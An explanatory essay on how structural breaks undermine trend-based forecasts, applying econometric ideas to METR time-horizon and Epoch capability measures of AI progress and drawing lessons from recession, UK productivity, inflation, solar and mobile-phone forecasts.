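# Structural breaks and forecasts of AI progress and deployment

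## What a structural break is and how it spoils a forecast

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series of figures. After a break, the old trend is no longer a reliable guide. Economists have worried about such changes since they first built forecasting models. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) cites a warning from October 1941 that economic relations observed in 1935–1939 might no longer exist. The same problem affects forecasts of artificial intelligence, many of which assume that a past growth rate will continue. This method, called trend extrapolation, works well while the trend lasts but can give forecasts that are too high or too low once it ends. Readers need some terms to judge, from past forecasts, whether people who forecast AI give breaks too little weight.

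A regime is a period in which the process behind a series keeps the same average level, growth rate and variability. A structural break ends one regime and starts another. The most harmful kind for forecasters is the location shift, a change in the average level or growth rate that a series keeps returning to. For example, an economy goes through a location shift if its average growth rate falls from 3% a year to 1%. A turning point is the date at which a series changes direction or pace. A recession begins at a turning point, but if growth is back at its 3% average two years later, no structural break has occurred. A discontinuity is a one-off jump far above the earlier trend, whether or not the pace changes afterwards.

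### Two measures of AI capability

METR, a research non-profit, tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times paid professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI then attempts the same task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

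GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a time horizon of two hours does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) puts time horizons 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by sight.

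The unit is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential. But if they are right, measured time horizons could grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes without any change in the underlying pace of AI development.

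Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to the research group Epoch AI. The best systems then score near the maximum, and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to deal with this problem. The ECI combines many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's *Overview*, into a single capability score for each system. Its statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The method uses systems that took several of the same benchmarks to link the results, then estimates how capable each system is and how hard each benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the joint scale to detect rapid accelerations, among other uses.

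The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a single score has no meaning alone. But a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper slope indicates faster progress. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of time horizon. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so past scores can also change slightly.

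### Telling a break from its lookalikes

Noise is the most common cause of false alarms about structural breaks. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With an interval that wide, a single estimate at twice the trend may be due entirely to the choice of tasks. If so, later estimates will tend to fall back towards the old trend, whereas after a break they stay away from it.

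A discontinuity is a one-off jump that permanently shifts the level of a series but leaves its later pace unchanged. Suppose a series runs 100, 110, 120, then jumps to 170 and continues 180, 190. Someone who extends the old line will be 40 too low in the year of the jump and every year after. Someone who forecasts only the yearly increase will make one large error, because the increases are 10, 10, 50, 10, 10.

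A change of slope is hard to see at first, but the forecast error it causes grows over time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies a time horizon by 13 and the faster one by 48. The earlier, smaller set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, with an interval of 129 to 211, so on that evidence the slope might not have changed at all. The case for a change was stronger by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

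The share of households that own a new device often follows an S-shaped curve. It grows almost exponentially at first, slows as it nears half its ceiling and flattens near the ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *s*), where *r* is the starting rate and *s* is the fraction of the ceiling already reached. The growth rate therefore falls to half of *r* at half the ceiling and to a tenth of *r* at nine tenths of the ceiling. This slowdown is a structural break for a forecaster who assumed constant growth, but not for one who used the right logistic curve, because *r* and the ceiling never changed. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, make the general point that whether a structural break occurs depends on the model as much as on the process that generates the data.

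Choosing an S-curve in advance helps less than it might seem, because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. METR warns that fitting a logistic curve to that part alone can give very different ceilings from small differences in the data. METR also sees no sign so far that growth in time horizon is slowing.

### Why a shift in the average does the damage

Michael Clements and David Hendry are econometricians, economists who fit statistical models to data, and they have spent decades on the question of why forecasts fail. Their central result needs one equation:

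yₜ = θ + β(zₜ₋₁ − κ) + εₜ

Here y is the quantity to forecast, such as this year's growth, and θ is its long-run average. The variable z is something that influences growth, κ is the average of z, and β is how strongly z affects growth. The last term, ε, is noise that averages zero. Because z − κ also averages zero, y averages θ.

Even if a forecaster knows all of these numbers exactly before θ moves to θ*, the forecasts will be biased afterward. Outcomes will average θ* while forecasts still average θ, so the forecasts will err by θ* − θ on average in every period until the forecaster changes the estimate of θ.

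Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know about z and leaves it out. The errors get larger, but they still average zero, since the missing term averages zero. Castle and colleagues explain that a model that omits variables does not fail systematically while the process stays the same. The omission can cause systematic errors when the average of z shifts, because θ then shifts with it. Adding z to the model helps only in part, because the forecaster would also have to foresee the shifts in z.

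Hendry and Mizon (2012) tested this in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, using artificial data in which each value carries over a fraction ρ of the one before. In one run they halved ρ from 0.8 to 0.4 while the long-run average stayed at zero, and the forecasts were barely less accurate. They then made the same cut in a series where it lowered the average from 50 to 17. These forecasts failed badly. Each of the first five was higher than the previous outcome, even though the series was falling sharply. In another run they halved ρ, raised the constant term from 10 to 50 and left a relevant variable out of the forecasting model. The changes offset each other, so the average stayed at 100 and the forecasts did not fail.

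Inertia also makes the first error smaller than the full shift, because the series needs time to reach its new average. The expected error one step after the break is (1 − ρ*)(θ* − θ), where ρ* is the new carry-over fraction. In the plunging series that is 0.6 × (17 − 50), or about −20, compared with a full shift of −33. These are single simulated runs, but the algebra applies generally to models that pull their forecasts back towards a fixed average. Whether human forecasters behave like such models is an empirical question. For AI, θ is usually a growth rate, such as doublings per year.

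A forecast based on a long-run average can be slow to adjust after a structural break. Suppose an economy grows by an average of 3% a year for forty years and 1% a year after that, and a forecaster uses the average of all the data. After ten years of slow growth, that average is (40 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 2.6%, so forecasts are still 1.6 points too high. After *k* years the excess is 80 / (40 + *k*) points, so it takes forty years of slow growth to fall to one point. With a longer record from before the break, the error would shrink even more slowly, because each extra year of old data keeps the average closer to 3%.

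Some methods adapt to a break more quickly. The crudest, which forecasts that next year's growth will equal last year's, is right on average from the second year of the new regime, but its forecasts are much noisier. Adapting quickly helps only once the break is in the data. Hendry and Mizon (1999) state in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* that no method is robust to an unanticipated break that comes after the forecast. Clements and Hendry add that the quick method then does no better on average than the elaborate model it would replace. The first miss after a break is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster's method, though a run of misses on the same side is much stronger evidence. A forecaster can still give the break some probability beforehand.

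### One miss, three possible faults

At least three different faults can cause an outcome to beat a forecast, and they call for different remedies. People readily conclude that the forecaster didn't anticipate change, but the miss alone doesn't show this.

A below-trend forecast predicts less progress than the existing trend implies, and it can fail even if no break occurs. Neglect of a future break means giving too little probability to a change that has not yet happened. A forecaster can make this mistake while following the current trend exactly. Late recognition means continuing to forecast from the old regime after it has ended, like the forecaster who still expects 2.6% growth ten years into the 1% regime.

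A single forecast error can combine these. Suppose the trend points to a time horizon of 20 hours by the end of the year, a forecaster predicts 10 hours, and the outcome is 40 hours. The forecast is two doublings too low, one because the forecaster predicted below the trend and the other because progress accelerated. Judging the second part of the error requires knowing when the acceleration began and whether the forecaster could have seen it when making the forecast.

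Many recorded AI forecasts come from superforecasters or expert panels. Superforecasters are people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and expert panels are groups of specialists who answer the same questions. Organisers usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all are ranked. A single forecaster can also have a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. Either kind of median can obscure a substantial chance of a break. Someone who gives 80% to a continued trend and 20% to a sharp acceleration will have a median close to the trend, so a median on the trend line does not by itself show that the forecaster ignored a possible break. Checking that requires the upper end of the distribution or a direct question about the chance of a break.

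Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, published such a distribution in January 2026. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she set her median at 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she judged her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

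That verdict may have been too harsh on the time-horizon forecast. Her median was above the long-run trend, and the new estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which is near her median, but the comparison is rough because they used new and harder tasks.

Even an outcome far outside her range would have proved little by itself. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, and if they never happen, the forecaster's probabilities are too high. Evidence of a fault has to come from many forecasts. Out of twenty independent events at 10% each, about two should occur, and six or more would occur by luck only about 1% of the time. But outcomes in AI are rarely independent. If one acceleration pushes twenty benchmark scores above their forecasts in the same year, the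 record contains much closer to one surprise than twenty.

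## Economic forecasts at recessions, booms and lasting shifts

Economists who forecast growth have faced many more turning points than AI forecasters have. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as any year in which a country's output fell, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. These amount to fewer than 153 independent tests, because 40 of the recessions happened in 2009, during one worldwide slump, and six were in Greece, one each year from 2008 to 2013.

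### The record at recessions, booms and recoveries

The private forecasts in the study come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys forecasters and publishes their average forecast, monthly for most countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) issues its own forecasts every April and October. Forecasters "missed" a recession if they predicted positive growth, and they raised a false alarm if they predicted a fall in output that did not happen. The average errors below cover recession years and are outcomes minus forecasts, in percentage points, so a negative number means the forecasts were too high on average.

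| Date of forecast | Private: missed (of 153) | Private: false alarms (of 1,153) | Private: average error | IMF: missed (of 153) | IMF: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 8 | −5.85 | 147 | −5.85 |
| October, year before | 139 | 18 | −4.82 | 136 | −5.15 |
| April, same year | 69 | 27 | −2.01 | 72 | −1.94 |
| October, same year | 35 | 33 | −0.41 | 40 | −0.52 |

In April of the year before a recession, private forecasters expected growth of about 3% on average, but output then fell by almost 3%. By October they had lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, and over the next six months they lowered them in 147, but the cuts were far too small. The IMF's economists did no better, and across all years their errors had a correlation of more than 0.9 with those of the private forecasters.

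Forecasters did slightly better from 2008 onwards. In April of the year before each recession, they foresaw 5 of 83, compared with none of 70 in the earlier years. In *Continuities and Discontinuities in Economic Forecasting*, Sinclair (2020) still calls the record dismal despite decades of new techniques, and advises policymakers to prepare for downturns that come without clear warning.

Forecasters also missed booms, which An and colleagues define as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts of that year's growth were about 1.5 percentage points too low.

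Forecasters seem to predict recoveries better than recessions. Loungani and Trehan compared forecasts of the two for 26 industrialised countries in a 2002 letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In April of the year before a recovery, forecasters expected growth of 2.1% on average, and actual growth was 2.0%. The equivalent error for recessions was 3.5 percentage points. At the start of the recovery or recession year itself, the errors were about 0.3 points for recoveries and almost 2 points for recessions.

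But forecasters may not have been any better at spotting recoveries. They predicted roughly normal growth for the following year before both recessions and recoveries, and this was usually right for recoveries because most recessions in rich countries end within a year. When a recession lasts longer, the forecast is wrong. Throughout 1991, forecasters expected 1992 to be a normal year for the United Kingdom, and they didn't accept until mid-1992 that the recession had entered a second year. In *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, Loungani, Stekler and Tamirisa used a larger set of countries and found that forecasts of recoveries also had errors, though smaller ones than forecasts of recessions.

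### What a missed recession proves

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the UK government's official forecasts and reviews them afterwards. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2016) uses "error" to mean only the arithmetic difference between forecast and outcome, without implying that it was avoidable.

Recessions are rare, so a forecaster who always predicts growth will usually be right. Suppose output falls by 3% in recession years and grows by 4% in all other years, and that nobody can tell a year ahead which is coming. With recessions in 12% of years, the unbiased forecast is the average outcome:

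0.12 × (−3) + 0.88 × 4 ≈ 3.2%

This forecaster never predicts a recession and is 6.2 points too high whenever one happens. The actual error in April of the year before was 5.85 points. So the study's most striking figure is about what we would expect from unbiased forecasters with almost no information about which years would be bad. Forecasts will look too high if we select recession years afterwards, and too low if we select boom years.

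On the same figures, the average outcome stays positive until the chance of a recession passes 57%. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of a recession, more than three times the usual rate, should still forecast 1.2% growth.

Every month, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 50 to 60 business economists for their growth forecasts and for the chance of a recession within 12 months. Stekler and Talwar (2011), in *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession*, compared the two sets of answers. The 2007–2009 US recession began in December 2007. The economists' average estimate of the chance of a recession rose substantially between November 2007 and March 2008, although it stayed below 50% until March. Over the same months, their average growth forecast was positive for every quarter of 2008, so the growth forecasts alone did not show that the economists were increasingly worried.

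The economists have less excuse for misjudging how bad the recession would be. In September 2008, just before the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, they expected very slow growth until the middle of 2009. Output instead shrank at annual rates of 6.3% in the last quarter of 2008 and 5.5% in the first quarter of 2009. By October nearly all of them predicted a recession, but at first they grossly underestimated its depth. The Federal Reserve's staff made similar forecasts.

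The counts for October of the recession year also support the base-rate defence. By then forecasters had predicted 151 recessions, and 153 occurred. They missed 35 recessions and predicted 33 that did not occur, so they no longer leaned towards optimism about whether output would fall.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, gives a central forecast of 1% growth for 2027 and a 20% chance that the economy contracts. If it does contract, a study like An and colleagues' will count the forecast as a missed recession, but that one outcome would not show that 20% was too low.

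### Nordhaus's test of revisions

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test that avoids the problem of hindsight because it uses every year, not only those that turned out badly. Its premise is that a forecast should already include everything the forecaster knows, so only news should change it. Nobody can predict news from older news, so the size and direction of one revision should not help predict the next.

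Suppose that in October a forecaster expects 3% growth for the coming year, and then bad news arrives that justifies a forecast of 1%. A forecaster who takes full account of the news cuts the forecast to 1% in April. Further news may raise or lower it by the following October, but the average change will be zero.

A more cautious forecaster goes only halfway each time, cutting from 3% to 2% in April and to 1.5% in October. Anyone who knows this habit can predict in April that the next forecast will be half a point lower, so the forecaster could have made that cut then.

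To test for the habit, researchers collect many pairs of successive revisions and fit a line:

later revision = α + β × earlier revision + error

Here α is a constant and β is the slope. If forecasters use all news immediately, β is zero. In the cautious example it is 0.5. A negative β means that forecasters tend to overreact and then partly reverse their revisions.

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) applied tests of this kind to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. An and colleagues regressed the April-to-October revision on the October-to-April revision across all 1,306 country-years. They estimated β at 0.35 for the private forecasts and 0.21 for the IMF's. Private forecasters who had cut a forecast by one point in April therefore tended to cut it by about another third of a point by October.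 If they made the same share of the remaining adjustment each time, they made about 65% of the full adjustment in the first revision.

Slopes were higher for emerging economies than for advanced ones, at 0.38 versus 0.29 in the private forecasts and 0.27 versus 0.09 in the IMF's. The regression accounts for only 18% of the variation in the private forecasters' revisions and 8% in the IMF's, so most of each revision was still unpredictable.

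Not every series shows the pattern. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a 2003 Bank of England paper, reports that forecasts of UK inflation were too high on average, but that its more robust tests found no significant inefficiency in the forecast revisions.

The evidence is also weaker for recession years than for ordinary ones. An and colleagues estimated a separate slope for recessions and got 0.35 − 0.26 = 0.09 for the private forecasts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that forecasters do not revise sluggishly in recessions. But the estimate is imprecise: its significance level implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so forecasters could still be revising fairly sluggishly.

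Loungani and colleagues, whose data end in 2008, got a different answer. For advanced economies they found a slope of 0.37 in normal times and 0.46 in recessions, so forecasters were at least as slow to revise in recessions. For emerging economies the slope fell from 0.60 to −0.33, which would mean that forecasters overreacted in recessions. Economists do seem to revise their growth forecasts too slowly in ordinary years, but it is unclear whether they also do so in recessions, because the two studies define recessions differently and use different revisions.

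### Why forecasts move slowly

An and colleagues offer three explanations without choosing between them. Forecasters may lack information, lack an incentive to predict recessions, or be reluctant to change their minds.

A lack of information would explain why private and IMF economists did equally badly despite having different employers, and why both missed booms. Economic data arrive late and can mislead. In the 2007–2009 recession, the figures available at the time showed no fall in US output until the third quarter of 2008, more than six months after the recession began. But forecasters had other warnings. Stekler and Talwar point to falling leading indicators, the collapse of the housing market and visible strains in the financial system. Unpredictable crises don't fully explain the failures either, because An and colleagues got very similar results when they left out recessions that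 followed a currency or debt crisis.

An average forecast can also adjust slowly because news reaches forecasters at different times, even if each one responds fully on learning it. Suppose half the forecasters in a survey learn some bad news in April and the other half in October. Each makes one full cut, but the average falls twice. This might be one reason β is lower for the IMF, which publishes a single forecast for each country. However, earlier research cited by An and colleagues found that individual forecasters update quite often.

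Some of the delay comes from the time it takes to produce a forecast. The OBR published its economic forecast on 28 October 2026, but the forecast used energy prices averaged over the ten working days to 19 August. Oil and gas futures rose in the meantime. Readers therefore had reason to expect a higher inflation forecast next time, even if the OBR's economists were not reluctant to revise.

Incentives might matter because a false alarm can harm a forecaster more than missing a recession that everyone else missed too. Loungani and Trehan quote the private forecaster Gary Shilling, who said in 2000 that most economists "are paid to be cheerleaders". But forecasters paid to be optimistic should not miss booms, and the IMF's economists do not depend on the same customers as private forecasters. Herding, in which forecasters stay close to the consensus, fits the evidence better because it would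 hold back forecasts of both recessions and booms. Loungani and Trehan cite research on three countries that found individual forecasters' predictions depended strongly on the previous month's consensus.

Nordhaus favoured a psychological explanation, that people are slow to accept news, whether it is good or bad. He and Steven Durlauf had studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982, and reported in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984) that forecasters were slow to process new information and seemed to dislike large, rapid changes. But a forecaster who privately expects a slump and fears looking inconsistent would publish the same numbers as one who has not yet accepted the bad news. Laboratory experiments on how people revise beliefs can separate these two explanations.

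### UK productivity after 2008

Forecasting that growth will return to its old average works after most recessions but fails after a location shift. The best-known British example of such a shift is in productivity, or output per hour worked. *Trend setters*, an October 2025 report from the Resolution Foundation think tank, puts productivity growth at 2.2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% a year afterwards.

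The OBR began forecasting in 2010, after this break had happened, so it needed to recognise the break rather than foresee it. Castle and Hendry, in *Can Economists Forecast the Future?*, use its productivity forecasts as an example of a "hedgehog" graph. Each forecast is a line that starts at the latest outcome and bends back towards the old growth rate, so over the years the lines stick out from the actual path like spines. *The Missing Link*, from the British economic research institute NIESR, attributes the errors to assuming that growth would return to its mean instead of analysing why productivity was weak.

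The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, from March 2025, acknowledges that successive forecasts were too high and that over ten years the OBR had lowered its assumption for trend productivity growth from about 2.2% to 1.25% a year. The largest cut, of 0.6 percentage points, came in November 2017, nine years after the crisis. Even after that cut, the OBR's 2018 projections, described in its *Productivity growth long term*, had productivity growth rising from 1.2% at the end of the five-year forecast to 2.0% from 2030–31 onwards.

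In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published revised data showing that productivity grew by 1.0% a year between 2010 and 2024, not 0.4%. The difference adds up to about 9% over the 14 years. The ONS had been relying on a survey that overstated the hours worked to produce the same output, mostly because it recorded too little annual leave. The table compares the OBR's assumptions with the original and revised averages.

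| Date of forecast | Productivity growth expected by the end of the forecast | Points above 2010–24 average, old data | Points above 2010–24 average, revised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2015 | About 2.2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| November 2017 | 1.2% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | About 1.25% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| November 2025 | 1.0% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| October 2026 | 1.1% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The gaps in the last three rows show how much the OBR expected growth to pick up. They are not forecast errors, since most of the forecast years have yet to come. Judged against the old data, the OBR still seemed to expect growth to more than double, but its latest forecast is close to the average since 2010 in the revised data. Moore reported the November 2025 cut in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. The OBR made that cut less than a year before the ONS revised the data upward.

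The break was real, and the OBR recognised it late. The OBR says that the slowdown remains in the revised data, though it is milder, and that its past forecasts now look less over-optimistic in some years. But about a third of the apparent error in the 2015 assumption came from error in the data, and most of the apparent continued optimism after 2017 has disappeared. The comparison with the years before the crisis may also change, because the ONS (2026) revised the figures back to 1997 when it made the new method its headline measure on 17 November. Output per hour is now 8.8% above its 2019 level, compared with 3.4% on the old method.

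The revision matters much less for the public finances. Pay and tax revenue depend more on output per worker, and the ONS raised its estimate of growth in that measure only from 0.6% to 0.7% a year. People had worked fewer hours than the statisticians thought, but had not produced more.

Data revisions also make the OBR's delay easier to understand. *Navigating in the fog*, a paper from the think tank IPPR that argued against the 2025 downgrade, notes that before the pandemic the ONS typically revised a year's productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction within three years, so a figure of 0.5% could later become 1.1%. That is a good reason to wait for a few more years of data before abandoning an old trend, but seven years of growth below forecast, from 2010 to 2017, were much harder to explain as noise.

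### Inflation in 2021–22 and after

Economists underestimated inflation. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) reviews forecasts for the financial year 2024–25 that the OBR made at three dates. In July 2020, early in the pandemic, the OBR did not anticipate the inflation that developed as the pandemic ended. The OBR argues that it could not have foreseen the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

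The forecasts from March 2023 and March 2024 are more revealing because the OBR already knew about the energy shock when it made them. It still underestimated inflation both times. Higher energy costs raised prices directly by about as much as it had forecast, but the second-round effects, in which wages and other prices rise in response, were much larger than forecast. The OBR thinks this was mainly because a shortage of workers let employees win bigger pay rises than it had expected. It overestimated the economy's real growth in the first forecast and underestimated it in the second, but underestimated growth in cash terms in both.

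The OBR first missed the shock, which may have been unavoidable, and then, for at least two years, underestimated how long the effects would last. It has since changed its assumptions about how far energy prices feed through to other prices, and some of its equations for short-term inflation.

It is less clear whether this was a structural break than it is for productivity. A central bank with a 2% target raises interest rates to push inflation back towards it, but no institution can do the same for productivity growth. Forecasters therefore have a better reason to expect inflation to return to its old average, though they can still expect this too soon or too often. Castle and Hendry found that the European Central Bank's forecasts of core inflation, which excludes volatile prices such as energy, showed the hedgehog pattern even before the surge of 2021–22.

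Forecasters now face a new energy shock, which may show whether they have learned from the last one. In November 2025, as Moore reported, the OBR expected UK inflation of 2.5% in 2026 and 2.0% in 2027. Its March 2026 forecast, finished just before the conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices, still put inflation at 2% in 2027. In July the Bank of England expected 3.0% for 2026 and 2.8% for 2027. By October the OBR had raised its own forecasts to 3.1% and 3.4%.

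The OBR and the Bank again forecast inflation close to the 2% target in 2028, at 2.1% and 1.8% respectively. The OBR expects weaker second-round effects than in 2022 because workers have less bargaining power now, with unemployment at about 5%. That is a specific reason to expect a faster return to 2%, but it depends on how wages respond, which the OBR misjudged last time. Based on its past errors, the OBR estimates a one-in-five chance that inflation will exceed 4.5% in 2027.

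## Forecasts of technology adoption, too low and too high

Economists can usually expect growth to return to near its old average, but people who forecast the spread of a new technology have no such average. They have to judge from a few years of data how fast it will spread and where it will stop. They have made large errors in both directions, such as expecting far too little solar power and far too much carbon capture.

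### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth* (24/7 Wall St., 2017) describes how Auke Hoekstra of Eindhoven University of Technology compared the solar projections in 13 editions with the capacity the world actually added each year. Annual additions rose steeply, but edition after edition projected that they would barely grow or would shrink.

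Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then drew much the same flat line from there. The line shows yearly additions of solar capacity, so a flat line means that the total keeps growing, but by the same amount each year, such as 50 GW. The chart looks like the hedgehog graph of UK productivity forecasts, except that the spines lie below the actual path.

Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) gives the IEA's projection from early 2016, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) gives the one from the 2018 edition. Private forecasts were also too low, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The table compares these projections with the 174 GW of solar added in 2021, as reported in PV Tech's *The world installed 174GW of solar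 in 2021* (2022). That was 20% more than in 2020, which implies that the 2020 figure was about 145 GW.

| Source and date | Projected yearly additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, early 2016 | 50 GW, levelling out and then declining from 2017 | About 145 GW in 2020, 174 GW in 2021 |
| IEA, 2018 | Steady decline to 90 GW by 2035 | 174 GW in 2021 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124 to 157 GW in 2021 | 174 GW in 2021 |
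| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | No more than 120 to 125 GW through 2024 | 174 GW in 2021 |

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey compared three IEA scenarios to try to work out which assumptions could produce the agency's flat lines. In the New Policies Scenario, which Hoekstra's chart uses, governments keep their current policies and renew them when they expire. In the second scenario the policies lapse, and in the third governments adopt stronger ones. In the IEA's 2017 projections, renewing the policies almost doubled yearly solar additions by 2040 compared with letting them lapse, and strengthening them roughly doubled additions again. Koomey concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, and perhaps the only one.

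That leaves out falling costs. The cost of a solar panel has historically dropped by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar power and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years. The total grows fivefold, which is about 2.3 doublings, so panels become 40–49% cheaper. People would very likely buy more than 100 GW a year as the price fell. Koomey also asked why policies that had produced rapid growth for a decade would suddenly produce none if governments kept them.

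He suggested that the IEA's model might cap the share of electricity from wind and sun, to reflect the difficulty of fitting them into existing grids. He and his colleagues had found such caps on wind power in a US government model. But this was a guess about the IEA's model, and Koomey could not see why a cap would take effect in the first year of every projection.

The IEA replies to such criticism that its scenarios are not forecasts. They show what would follow from a given set of policies, so a scenario can turn out too low without any fault in the model if governments later adopt stronger policies. This is fair, but it does not explain the whole gap. Even the most progressive scenarios since 1993 vastly underestimated solar growth, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The flat projection in the 2016 edition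 already accounted for the pledges governments had made in Paris, as Mother Jones' *In 2002, the IEA Predicted Solar Was Going Nowhere* (2017) pointed out.

The IEA also had to keep raising its short-range forecasts. In 2021 it raised its growth forecast for wind and solar power by 25%, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). The new forecast for 2021 was nearly 40% higher than the one from May 2020. Part of the error arose because the IEA had expected the pandemic to damage the industry much more than it did.

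Most of these forecasts were below trend. Solar additions kept growing much as before, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have done better. Every year, the IEA's projections implied that this growth would end, a structural break that did not occur.

The IEA's more recent solar projections have been higher. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) said that the IEA had at last begun to take solar power seriously. Between its 2021 and 2022 editions, the IEA raised its main projection of solar capacity in 2030 from 2,550 GW to 3,020 GW. One IEA forecast from 2022 was slightly too high. It expected the world to add 260 GW that year, but capacity rose by about 230 GW, from 953 GW to 1,185 GW.

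### Mobile phones

The most famous forecast about mobile phones, that there would be only 900,000 users by 2000, has no reliable source. In the usual story, experts gave this forecast to the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* attributes it to the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 and applies it to the United States. The newsletter *So What?* also names McKinsey but applies the figure to the whole world. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in about 1994, attributed it to AT&T's Bell Labs without citing a source. In another version, the entrepreneur Craig McCaw came across the number in an AT&T document in 1981. None of these accounts leads back to an original document.

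A different estimate has a clearer origin. From 1979 AT&T ran a trial in Chicago with 2,000 real customers, partly to learn how price would affect demand. According to Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, the trial led to the conventional view that 2% of the population might eventually subscribe. The United States had about 230 million people at the time, so 2% was 4.6 million, five times the number in the story. The estimate covered the whole potential market, so it does not rule out a lower forecast for 2000. It was still far too low, since the country had 5.3 million subscribers by 1990 and over 25 million by February 1995, as Anderson (1995) told Congress in *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry*.

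Other forecasts from the time have a date and a named source. RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008) quotes a forecast by Donald Porter, a marketing director at a telephone company, that seemed boastful at the time. Leinster made another in *Mobile phones* (*Fortune*, 1984). The last forecast in the table comes from RCR Wireless News' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN’T* (1999).

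| Forecaster and date | US subscribers forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Porter, early 1984 | Over 2 million by 2000 | 97 million |
| Leinster, August 1984 | Nearly 1 million by 1990, in the first eight cities | 5.3 million nationwide |
| Industry analysts, 1993 | 25 million by 1997 | Over 25 million by February 1995 |

Analysts in 1993 joked about how wrong the early forecasts had been, then published new ones that were also too low. Leinster's forecast is easier to defend. His figure assumed that prices would stay at their introductory level, which he called unlikely, so he meant it as a minimum.

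Forecasts for the first few months were much more accurate. Davis reports a survey of 27 local networks in which subscriber numbers after six months were 14% above the original forecasts. Porter's forecast for 2000 was too low by a factor of 48. Companies could estimate how many people would buy an expensive car phone straight away, but they could infer little from that about demand for a cheap phone that fitted in a pocket.

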